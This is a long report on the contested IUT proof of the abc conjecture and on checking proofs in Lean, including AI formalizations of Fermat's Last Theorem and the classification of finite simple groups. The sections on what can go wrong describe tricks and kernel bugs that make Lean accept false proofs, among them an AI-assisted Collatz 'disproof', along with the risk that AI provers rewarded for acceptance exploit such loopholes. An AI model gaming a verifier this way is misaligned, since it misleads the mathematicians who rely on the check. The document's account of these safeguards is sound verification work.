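The editors announced the acceptance at a press conference at Kyoto University on 3 April 2020. They told reporters that Mochizuki had recused himself and that they had decided without him, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published* (Yirka, 2020). Despite that article's title, the proof was not published until eleven months later. A separate editorial board had overseen the refereeing. Its chairmen, Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, were Mochizuki's colleagues at the institute, and Tamagawa is a well-known expert in anabelian geometry, the field on which IUT draws most.

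The papers appeared online on 5 March 2021 and in print about a month later. EMS Press' *Special issue on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021) is a double issue consisting of a one-page preface and the four papers, which fill about 720 pages. The editors named the members of the special board but not the referees. A commenter on Woit's (2021) blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* pointed out that the editors wrote only that "several mathematicians" had accepted an invitation to referee the papers.

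The editors published no mathematical answer to Scholze and Stix. Around the time the issue appeared, Tamagawa told a Japanese news outlet that the counterarguments had been exhausted and the two sides might never agree, according to a rough translation posted by a commenter. He hoped young researchers would read the papers seriously and improve on them. His remarks explain why the editors stopped waiting for agreement, but not why they thought the objection was wrong.

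### The debate of April 2020

The announcement set off a long argument in the comments on Woit's blog, which he edited into a single document and introduced in *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture* (Woit, 2020). Scholze argued in the comments that no proof of the kind Mochizuki was attempting could work. Taylor Dupuy, a number theorist who had studied IUT, replied that Scholze had not shown this rigorously. Dupuy did not think the Scholze–Stix report was enough to reject the papers, and he wanted to see the published version before deciding. But he did not claim that the papers contained a proof, and according to Woit nobody else in the discussion claimed to have found an understandable and convincing one. Scholze also asked repeatedly for a diagram with certain properties, which Mochizuki should have been able to supply if the objection was mistaken. A year later nobody had produced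 it.

Two anonymous commenters described their own dealings with the papers. One said they had spent most of three months on them in 2013 and were shocked, on reaching Corollary 3.12, to find that nothing was really proved. The other said they had turned down an early invitation to referee the papers. They expected that the referees would have to check an extremely long work in an obscure style and then struggle to get the author to rewrite it, so they advised the editors to reject the papers at once and reconsider them only after a complete rewriting. Nobody can confirm either story, but if the second is true, the editors were warned about the exposition years before they were warned about the mathematics.

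Woit knew of no other case in which a reputable journal had published a proof of a major result after experts had publicly argued that it was flawed. Another commenter, Timothy Chow, thought the case less unusual. He wrote that doubtful papers by well-known authors do get published, because mathematicians are reluctant to call a paper wrong unless they can point to a false statement in it. His example was Hsiang's claimed proof of the Kepler conjecture, which was also published and disputed. Chow did think it was new that two people who were not referees had objected in public before publication. Woit answered that Hsiang had followed a known strategy. Even a sceptical reviewer, who found no acceptable proofs for many of Hsiang's key statements, thought the strategy might work, whereas Scholze objected to Mochizuki's whole approach.

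### The review and the reply

In 2021 Scholze reviewed the four papers for zbMATH Open, a database in which mathematicians summarise and assess published work. The database therefore lists the refereed papers with a review that disputes them. According to Joshi (2024), in *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report*, Scholze argued in the review that any two Hodge theaters, the models of arithmetic that Mochizuki builds, are isomorphic. This would mean that their structures match exactly and nothing is gained by keeping them apart.

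Mochizuki replied to his critics at the time of publication with a 65-page manuscript. He did not name Scholze or Stix and called them the "redundant copies school". He wrote that every mathematician with whom he had had a technically meaningful discussion found their assertions absurd, and he used a long section on elementary mathematical errors to explain his position. Woit thought the manuscript destroyed Mochizuki's credibility and that its technical part only repeated the original papers. Woit is not an expert in the field and had already taken a side, but Mochizuki's report that his own contacts all agree with him does not explain why the disputed step is valid.

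Mochizuki's manuscript contains one fair complaint, that his critics relied too much on their own confidence. He had looked for their justification for treating the copies as identical, and said he found only statements of the form "I don't see why not".

Mochizuki's later defence rests mainly on how much examination the theory has had. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) counts five refereed papers in two journals and five surveys, four of them published, and says that mathematicians have verified the theory "countless times". His institute held a special year on IUT from April 2021 to March 2022, with four workshops. Lectures and workshops test a proof when the people attending are able and willing to object. Woit noticed that the special year's final meeting, in September 2021, seemed to have attracted no participants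 from outside Kyoto and Nottingham, where Fesenko had worked.

### Whether the conflict of interest matters

The editorial conflict of interest matters to people who cannot read the papers and have to rely on the journal's acceptance as evidence that the proof is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same process would have been to reject a flawed proof. Who edits the journal has no effect on whether the proof is correct.

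PRIMS took the usual precautions. Mochizuki, its editor-in-chief, stood aside, and the board's members put their names to the decision. One commenter on Woit's post argued that the few experts in anabelian geometry were the right people to judge the papers and could not be obliged to answer every outsider who misunderstood the theory. An independent journal would have had to choose its referees from much the same small group. But Stix, who disputes the proof, belongs to that group, so the experts themselves disagreed. Woit suggested that some referees might have had reason to fear for their careers if they rejected the proof. He offered no evidence for this, but Mochizuki could have avoided the suspicion by submitting to another journal.

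The editors' silence did more damage than their connection to the author. Scholze and Stix had publicly objected to one step in the proof of Corollary 3.12 well before the journal made its decision. If the referees had an answer, the editors could have released that part of a report without identifying who wrote it, as Woit pointed out. Another commenter, Jens Franke, proposed that journals name the referees who approve a paper, as the chemistry publication *Organic Syntheses* has done for about a century. That would give referees credit for their work, but it would not have helped much here. If the board had published a convincing proof of the corollary, other specialists could have checked it, and it would hardly have mattered who wrote it or where Mochizuki worked.

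### Joshi's third position

Joshi, the University of Arizona mathematician who thinks both sides are wrong, spent a sabbatical with Mochizuki in spring 2018, around the time of Scholze and Stix's visit. During the sabbatical, Mochizuki lectured to him on a related theorem in geometry. In 2020 Mochizuki contributed a passage to one of Joshi's preprints.

Joshi's argument concerns what Mochizuki calls arithmetic holomorphic structures, roughly the different versions of ordinary arithmetic that his proof compares. The proof needs many of these structures, and Joshi says that Mochizuki asserts their existence without proving it. On this account, the gap is in the proof of Theorem 3.11, before Corollary 3.12, which is supposed to follow from the theorem. In Joshi's view, Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that there cannot be many such structures.

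To find them, Joshi looks at the calculation of a curve's fundamental group, which starts from a base point. For a curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system built around a prime p, a base point comes with a large field K in which every polynomial equation has a solution. Many such fields exist for each prime, and not all are equivalent. Scholze and Stix relied on Mochizuki's theorem that the group determines the curve. Joshi replies that the group does not determine K, so two copies that look identical can differ in their base points.

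Joshi compares this with surfaces. All surfaces with the same number of holes can be stretched into one another, but they can have many different geometries. Classical Teichmüller theory studies those differences, which would be lost if matching surfaces were treated as identical. Joshi also claims to have proved that the link between theaters includes the factors j² that Scholze and Stix said would disappear. He uses perfectoid fields, which belong to a theory for which Scholze is famous.

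In June 2024 Joshi said he was neutral on whether abc had been proved, because he was still working out remaining details in his own papers. By March 2025 he had revised them and announced that his work and Mochizuki's together prove the conjecture. His papers were preprints, and he cited no referee or independent specialist in the announcement who had confirmed the claim.

Neither side accepted Joshi's account. According to Joshi, Scholze defended the original objection in an online discussion, with support from the number theorist Will Sawin. Joshi also reports that he and Scholze talked in detail in June 2024 and agreed that Mochizuki should have put the geometric objects first and the groups second. That agreement was not an endorsement of Joshi's repair. Mochizuki rejected Joshi's work outright, and had twice denied that perfectoid fields were relevant to his own papers. In his 2025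 report, Mochizuki compares Joshi's preprints to chatbot hallucinations and argues that Joshi has published no refereed research in the two fields they depend on. A lack of publications may be a reason to read a paper with caution, but it does not identify an error. Like the claim it was meant to repair, Joshi's claim needs specialists to work through a long series of papers, and few have shown any wish to.

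### The prizes

In July 2023 Nobuo Kawakami, the founder of the Japanese company Dwango, offered a million dollars for the first paper to show "an essential flaw" in IUT. According to ZEN Mathematics Center's *Introduction of the IUT Challenger Prize*, the paper must have passed peer review at a journal that MathSciNet covers and that has published at least ten papers on arithmetic geometry in the past decade. Kawakami alone decides whether it wins, using a method he keeps secret.

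Scholze and Stix's manuscript does not qualify for the prize, because no journal has published it. Their basic objection, that a step in the proof has no justification, would also be hard to turn into a winning paper, because journals publish theorems and this objection is not one. To win, a critic would probably have to prove that the theory cannot yield the inequality, which is much harder than showing that the published papers do not prove it. If nobody ever wins the prize, that will therefore be very weak evidence that the proof is sound.

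A companion award, the IUT Innovator Prize, rewards work that develops the theory. The first, worth $100,000, went to a paper by Mochizuki, Fesenko, Hoshi, Arata Minamide and Wojciech Porowski, according to ZEN University's *1st IUT innovator award winning paper decided*. The Inter-universal Geometry Center commissioned the panel of experts that chose the paper, and ZEN University lists Fesenko as the centre's deputy director. The prize shows that the theory has a patron and a group of active researchers, but it is not an independent judgement on the disputed step.

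### Two attempts to check the argument with Lean

Kawakami's support also helped to produce Project LANA, the attempt to check IUT with Lean and the most informative development since 2018. ZEN University, a Japanese online university, announced the project on 31 March 2026. The group had worked in secret since the autumn of 2023. ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) collects its members' statements.

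The project's leader, Fumiharu Kato, was sympathetic to IUT. He had written a popular book in 2019 that treated it as correct, and he defended it in a magazine column in 2021. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team took up a challenge from Scholze in December 2020 and finished checking the mathematics in Lean by July 2022. Commelin had said that he would consider doing the same for IUT only if experts in the theory took part. Hoshi, who took part in the 2018 talks alongside Mochizuki, joined to explain it. Kedlaya had concluded that the inconsistency Scholze and Stix seemed to have found came from a miscommunication, and he offered to make the case to mainstream number theorists if the project reached a positive verdict.

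After more than a year of discussions and boot camps in four countries, many members were still stuck at the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Topaz said they had approached one point from several directions and could now state it precisely enough to write it in Lean, but could not get past it. Hoshi said many of his colleagues felt there was "some insurmountable wall" there, and blamed his own shortcomings in explaining it.

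The group published an interim report on 17 July 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), two points remained unclear to many members. Mochizuki calculates the size of the q-pilot, one of the two quantities in the corollary, in two ways and treats the results as equivalent by definition, but his papers do not clearly explain why they are equivalent. His algorithm also has several possible outputs, and the papers do not make clear how one of them is identified with the data that the input determines. The project suspended judgement on whether this was a real gap or a failure of understanding.

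In the report, the project's members also criticize Scholze and Stix. A reader quoted the discussion of their argument in a comment on Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026). The members agree that the loop of comparisons Scholze and Stix drew is inconsistent and that repairing it would ruin the inequality. But they read Mochizuki as comparing two quantities inside one theater, not sizes across the link between two theaters, so the inconsistent loop does not by itself refute his strategy. The strategy then depends on a compatibility statement that the members found "not manifestly false" but could not prove.

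Woit read the report as vindicating Scholze and Stix and proving that the refereeing had failed. He wrote that the project had found a gap where they said it was, but had called it a wall. He is right that the location is the same and that nobody has supplied the missing argument. He is less accurate in saying that Scholze and Stix never claimed to have shown the gap could not be fixed, since they also wrote that no small modification could rescue the strategy. The project's analysis supports their finding that the papers do not contain a proof, but weakens their reason for thinking the approach is hopeless.

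Four days after the report, New Scientist ran an article headlined "Effort to solve biggest controversy in mathematics has made no progress". The headline is fair in that the project reached no verdict, but a mixed group that included one of Mochizuki's closest colleagues had reduced a dispute over hundreds of pages to a statement that someone could try to prove or refute.

Mochizuki has his own Lean project, with Hoshi and others. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, April 2026) describes five stages. The first covers the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, and the second covers the proof of Theorem 3.11. Later stages work back through the first two papers and two decades of earlier results, and the last covers the numerical estimates. At that point he was still early in the first stage, and he called the code skeletal and not yet fit for release.

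Mochizuki considers the logic of his proof simple. He wants to use Lean mainly to record it precisely, so that nobody can misread it, rather than to find out whether he is right. He argues that specialists will not study the papers without some confidence that they are correct, and cannot gain that confidence without studying them. A machine-checked outline could break the deadlock.

To show how the proof is meant to work, he replaces the theta-link with a simpler map, which sends x to its N-th power, and uses it to glue one copy of a number system to another. If h is the size of x on a logarithmic scale, the size of its N-th power is N × h. If some algorithm, using only what the two copies share, could show that this step changes the size by at most a small error c, then N × h ≤ h + c, which would limit h as his earlier example limited A. No such algorithm can exist for the ordinary integers,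 because log |x| has no upper limit. Mochizuki claims that Theorem 3.11 provides one for the data attached to an elliptic curve.

Mochizuki's plan inserts an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", between the theorem and the corollary. The code he described in April covers only the part from 3.11.5 to the corollary, and his group was still writing the part that leads up to 3.11.5. If Lean accepts the code, it will confirm that the corollary follows from 3.11.5 as stated in the code, but not that his papers prove 3.11.5 in that form. Project LANA's difficulty will probably reappear on that second question, since Mochizuki says that both parts depend on a property relating the algorithm's input to its output, and that relation is part of what the project could not follow. He wrote in April that the code had overcome the communication problem with Lean experts who knew little of IUT, but in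 July many members of Project LANA, where Hoshi does the explaining, still could not follow the step.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Mochizuki maintains that his critics have not met their own obligations. In the 2025 report, a response to a critical article by J. D. Boyd, he cites the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which authors should announce potential new theorems only when they believe they can provide full details in a timely manner. He says that Scholze and Stix have not provided such details for their central assertion, that their simplified version of his theory has implications for the original. He adds that they have refused his repeated offers of further discussion.

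That demand is reasonable for their claim that no small change would rescue the strategy, but not for their claim that the papers lack a proof. The same code applies to Mochizuki, who announced the theorem.

Someone who doubts a theorem in a refereed journal is normally expected to find the mistake, because the referees have presumably dealt with the obvious questions. This presumption is weak for Corollary 3.12, because the objection came before publication and the editors never said how the referees had dealt with it. A reader who says only that a step does not follow can always be told to study harder, but Mochizuki did respond to counterexamples. In October 2012 Vesselin Dimitrov posted counterexamples to an estimate in the fourth paper, and Mochizuki corrected it, as Joshi recounts.

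Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish mathematician claims AI breakthrough on decades-old problem* reported in December 2026 that Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the abc conjecture, produced with Claude. It reaches the same conclusion as Mochizuki's papers but does not supply the step they lack, so that step still needs to be justified.

An objection deserves an answer when qualified readers have made a serious effort to learn the theory, identify the disputed step, and can say what would satisfy them, though an author cannot be expected to answer every misunderstanding of a theory as unfamiliar as IUT. By July 2026, Project LANA's members had done all of this with help from one of Mochizuki's collaborators, and they still had no proof of the compatibility they needed.

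## Proofs checked by computer

Project LANA aimed to use Lean to settle an argument between experts. An earlier and better-known use of proof-checking software began when a journal's referees gave up checking a proof that nearly all of them thought was right.

### The Kepler conjecture, 1998 to 2014

In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in August 1998, part of which a student, Samuel Ferguson, wrote.

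There are infinitely many ways to arrange spheres, so Hales first showed that any arrangement denser than Kepler's must contain one of about 5,000 types of cluster. For each type, a computer then worked out an upper limit on the density. This meant solving about 100,000 linear programs, which are problems of maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

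The Annals of Mathematics gave the proof to twelve referees. In 2003, after four years of work, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The Annals published a 121-page account of the proof in 2005, and another journal printed the full text a year later.

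Hales had meanwhile started a project called Flyspeck to write out the whole proof, including the calculations, for proof assistants, which are programs that check every logical step of a proof written in their own formal language. He expected the work to take twenty years, but the team finished in August 2014, using two systems called HOL Light and Isabelle. Readers of the 1998 proof had to trust that Hales's programs did what he intended, whereas the proof assistants derived the result of each calculation from the rules of logic. The formal proof confirmed the referees' belief that the original was sound, but the team also found and repaired errors in the original text, which justified the referees' decision not to certify it.

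### Scholze's challenge, 2020 to 2022

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began with Scholze's challenge to check a piece of his own work in Lean. With Dustin Clausen, he was developing condensed mathematics, which rebuilds topology so that it works better with algebra. They needed one theorem to bring the real numbers into the theory, and its proof was so intricate that Scholze had spent much of 2019 on it. Study groups around the world were reading the theory, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before this proof. He still had small doubts about the proof and feared that readers would take his word for it. Voevodsky similarly explained that his own errors had survived because readers trusted him.

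By the middle of 2021 the volunteers who took up the challenge had checked the technical core, the part Scholze had doubted. Lean FRO's *About*, a history by the non-profit organisation that maintains Lean, dates the completion to July 2021, but checking the full theorem took another year.

The work also improved the proof. To write it in Lean, the team had to work out exactly what each step used, and replaced a deep result that Scholze had cited with a more elementary construction. Scholze said the process taught him what makes the argument work. Unlike most formal proofs of 2026, this one was written by people who discussed it with Scholze as they went.

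### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains about 2.5 million lines of definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed. The following short theorem says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
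```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It takes four natural numbers, assumes that a is twice m and b is twice n, and concludes that a + b is twice m + n. The last line is the proof, which consists of three rewriting instructions. The first two replace a with 2m and b with 2n, and the third applies the distributive law. Both sides of the equation are then identical, so nothing remains to prove.

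A large program in Lean called the elaborator carries out these instructions and builds a proof object, an expression that spells out every step. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, meaning a category of objects, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks the proof object and accepts the theorem only if the object has the stated type. The elaborator can therefore contain bugs without making a false theorem pass, as long as the kernel works correctly.

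Every formal proof ultimately rests on axioms. Mathlib uses three, and Lean can list the ones behind any theorem:

- `propext` says that two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` says that when related objects are grouped together, their groups are equal.
- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that is not empty.

Mathematicians use all three principles routinely. An author can add other axioms, but according to Lean's documentation, a badly chosen axiom can make false statements provable, and Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest.

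The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof:

```
theorem nonsense : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

Lean processes this file and prints only a warning. If the user asks for the theorem's axioms, the list contains `sorryAx`, the placeholder axiom that lets `sorry` prove anything. Using `sorry` lets a team write down the plan of a long proof and fill in the pieces in any order. A finished proof must not contain `sorry`, including in the lemmas it depends on.

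### What can still go wrong

The kernel checks only that a proof object matches a formal statement, so somebody still has to compare that statement with the original conjecture, a step known as a statement check. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives a simple example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The claim is therefore false, although Lean accepts it as well formed.

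A mistake that makes the formal statement false does little harm, because nobody can prove it. One that makes it easier to prove than the original is much worse, because the computer will accept a proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

An expert can read the Fermat statement in seconds, but other conjectures need long chains of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A mathematician would have to understand those lines just to understand the Lean statement of the conjecture.

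Code earlier in a file can also change the meaning of what follows. A discussion that Jason Rute started on the Lean community's forum, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), includes two ways to do this. An author can redefine something basic, such as addition, so that a familiar-looking formula means something else. Or the author can put contradictory assumptions before the theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof will then be valid but won't show that the theorem is true.

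An extra axiom can have the same effect. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, which Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that it exploited a faulty function for slicing text. By the function's logical definition, one slice of a sentence was empty, but the compiled version returned the whole sentence. The proof used a command called `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. It could therefore show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem followed from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and the printed list of axioms revealed the trick because it contained a fourth entry.

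Honest authors also run into this problem. One participant in the forum discussion, Boris Alexeev, said he had unknowingly posted proofs that used `native_decide`. Another recalled that some proofs in a 2025 paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that inserted `sorry` without a warning when a search for a lemma failed. Checking the list of axioms would have exposed these proofs too.

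The kernel can also contain mistakes, which users cannot find by reading a list of axioms. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help and free of `sorry`. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one component of certain complicated definitions, so a program could hide a malformed expression there and prove a contradiction. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reported a short example that reproduced the bug, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour later.

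The Collatz file had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the same fault, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated fault, and the false proof exploited both faults. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

An ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger such a fault by accident. To reach the bug, code had to send definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing the elaborator, which would have rejected them. But an AI system rewarded when Lean accepts a proof may find a loophole even if nobody wants it to cheat, so kernel faults are a bigger concern than they were when people wrote all the proofs.

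### Safeguards

The Lean FRO's main protection against altered statements and extra axioms is a program called Comparator. Someone the reader trusts writes a challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the claimant supplies a solution file. Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly the theorem in the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's standard three. It also replays the proof through the kernel, separately from the program that built it. The claimant's file cannot change the meaning of the theorem, because the statement comes from the challenge file.

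Comparator relies on the challenge being written carefully. Reservoir, the directory of Lean software, carries a warning about challenges that leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks the solver to choose a statement S and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when S is. The organiser hopes S will be "true" or "false", but a solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof one trivial line.

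Comparator also could not detect the Collatz fault, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Another kernel fault, found a few days earlier with an AI model's help, did not affect Comparator. After the Collatz fault, the Lean team made nanoda a default part of Comparator's online service and began to update it daily. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, helped the team search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security. The search found more mistakes, which the team fixed.

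Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubted that additional checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written a few days after the Collatz file appeared, he said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared Lean's stored proof objects to a spare car that one tows everywhere and that fails when the first car does. In his view, Lean's kernel has to do too much, whereas systems in the tradition of Isabelle keep the kernel small and need no proof objects. He added that Isabelle has had faults of its own.

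Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the faults found in Selsam's search. This answers much of Paulson's objection, although the Lean team found those faults by searching for them, not because nanoda had rejected a published proof. Even in the Collatz case, the false proof needed two separate bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

By October the Lean team had a command, described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under close human supervision. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so the argument is slightly circular. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also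 have a bug, so the team produced a version in Rust and proved that it follows the same procedure. A false theorem would probably get past both versions only if two unrelated compilers went wrong in compatible ways.

The community has been slower to agree on what a claimant should provide. In December 2025, Rute asked for clear guidance on claimed solutions to well-known problems, a properly tested Comparator and trustworthy challenge files. He was willing to allow an axiom that stands for a difficult published result, but thought that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Others pointed to an existing advice page titled "Did you prove it?". Buzzard replied that cranks would not read any advice and would believe a flattering chatbot instead. Timothy Chow observed that a famous conjecture is easier to handle than a lemma in an obscure preprint, because experts can agree in advance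 on one formal statement of the conjecture. For the lemma, an ordinary referee has to judge whether the Lean version matches the printed one.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, now distinguishes between honest and malicious proofs. A reader who worries only about honest mistakes needs fewer precautions than one who suspects a deliberate attempt to mislead. In a November 2026 post, Buzzard advises readers to ask whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel accepts it.

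*The Footprint Moved* reports the same checks on the 26 Lean files behind the pages of the website Artificial Wasteland. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and the only change to the axiom lists was that eight theorems gained one of the usual three axioms. This is a small site's audit of its own work, but the results fit Alexeev's view that the mismatch between formal and informal statements is the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

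### The change of scale in 2026

Until 2026 mathematicians had to do most of the translation into Lean themselves. According to Anthropic's announcement of its Fermat proof, the computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing Wiles's proof about a decade after its publication. Buzzard's team at Imperial College London began a community effort in 2024, with funding until 2029. During the funded period they planned to assume the deep results known by the late 1980s and formalize the rest of the proof.

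AI developers were trying to automate the work, a process they call autoformalization. Progress was uneven at first. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reported that the results were riddled with errors. A textbook is a hard test because it contains many definitions and theorems, and each formal statement has to match the printed one, while a project aimed at one famous theorem has only one final statement to get right.

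Anthropic began such a project on 7 August 2026, and its Claude agents finished the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem eleven days later. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the agents divided the work on a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a tree of statements with Fermat's theorem at the top. An agent could prove a statement by assuming the ones directly below it, and other agents then proved those, until every branch ended in a statement already in Lean's library. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no other Lean code and no mathematics.

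The agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. One agent argued in general terms for a lemma that was false, and a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a particular case. Such mistakes wasted time but could not make the final result wrong, because a false lemma has no proof. Earlier attempts without Prove2Me had failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project.

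When the last branch closed, the platform marked the theorem as proved, but it had checked each piece separately. The team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as one project, which would have failed if any `sorry` or additional axiom had remained. Comparator confirmed the statement, and nanoda accepted the proof. Buzzard also compiled the code independently, but his own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* he calls it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". Quanta Magazine reported that by November Anthropic's newer model needed only 30 hours for the same task.

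Axiom, an AI company, then formalized the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group can be broken down into simple ones. Under the classification, each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) estimates that the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

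The project also gave an unusually detailed view of errors in published papers. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 papers, all minor and correctable. Axiom's own account, which counts differently, describes most of the problems as typographical errors, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions, but lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a component of the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one published argument for the theorem was faulty, so they used a different one.

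These counts support the suspicion of Greiffenhagen's editors that refereed papers contain many small mistakes, most of which do not invalidate the theorems. The counts do not give an error rate for mathematics as a whole, because specialists had studied this proof far more closely than most.

The statement of the classification is much harder to check than that of Fermat's theorem. Fermat's theorem involves only whole numbers and powers, so a reader can confirm the formal version at a glance, and a bad definition somewhere in the 13 million lines cannot weaken it. The statement of the classification requires definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, most of which are missing from Mathlib. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions matter for the statement, and in November he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks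 Axiom's success in proving the statement is the strongest evidence that it is right. This is reasonable, since an error in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false and the proof impossible. But a successful proof would not reveal every error, such as a definition that is too broad.

In November Axiom also released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the formal version as a library of some 16 million lines for other projects to build on. Johan Commelin, who now directs an organisation that supports Mathlib, told Quanta Magazine that Axiom had "done impressive things".

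De Moura says that the current method of rechecking proofs with external kernels cannot cope with very large projects. He mentions one theorem whose code exceeds 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion.

### Correct without being clear

Few mathematicians doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before August 2026, so Anthropic's proof did little to change what they believed. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, wrote that the proof "hardly caused a stir". According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks the proof reveals a great deal about what formalization can now do but nothing new about mathematics.

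Anthropic also published Claude's comparison of its own proof with the Imperial College project, and it lists many faults in Claude's proof. The files have no comments explaining the mathematics, and the names of the auxiliary lemmas are machine-generated. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file. The deep theorems of Mazur and Ribet appear only in the special cases the argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as formal versions of the general theorems. When the team moved the code to a newer version of Lean, about a quarter of the proof files had to change. A mathematician who wants to understand why Fermat's theorem is true will learn much more from the 1995 papers.

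A valid formal proof does not repair a faulty published one, as with the botched version of Euclid's proof. The classification is correct, but the published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem is still faulty because Axiom's agents worked around the error.

Formal checking also does not show whether a theorem is worth knowing. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35. A journal's editors have to decide whether a result is interesting as well as correct, and Lean helps them judge only correctness.

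Some people hope to combine the two kinds of work. Anthropic expects authors to routinely publish a formal proof alongside an explanation for human readers, and does not think that one should replace the other. Claude's comparison suggests that people could rewrite parts of its code for Mathlib, using the existing files as a reference. Mathlib's rules would require them to understand everything they submit, and its volunteers already had more than 2,600 open contributions in mid-2026.

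## AI laboratories' first claims, October 2025 to July 2026

Anthropic released its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that Lean could check in full. In the ten months before that, AI laboratories and their staff announced mathematical results in other forms, including a boast on social media, a bundle of ten written proofs and a single formula. Other mathematicians had to assess each one.

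### The Erdős problems, October 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered small cash prizes for solving them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website that lists the problems and marks each one as open or solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 problems moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of the solutions were already years old.

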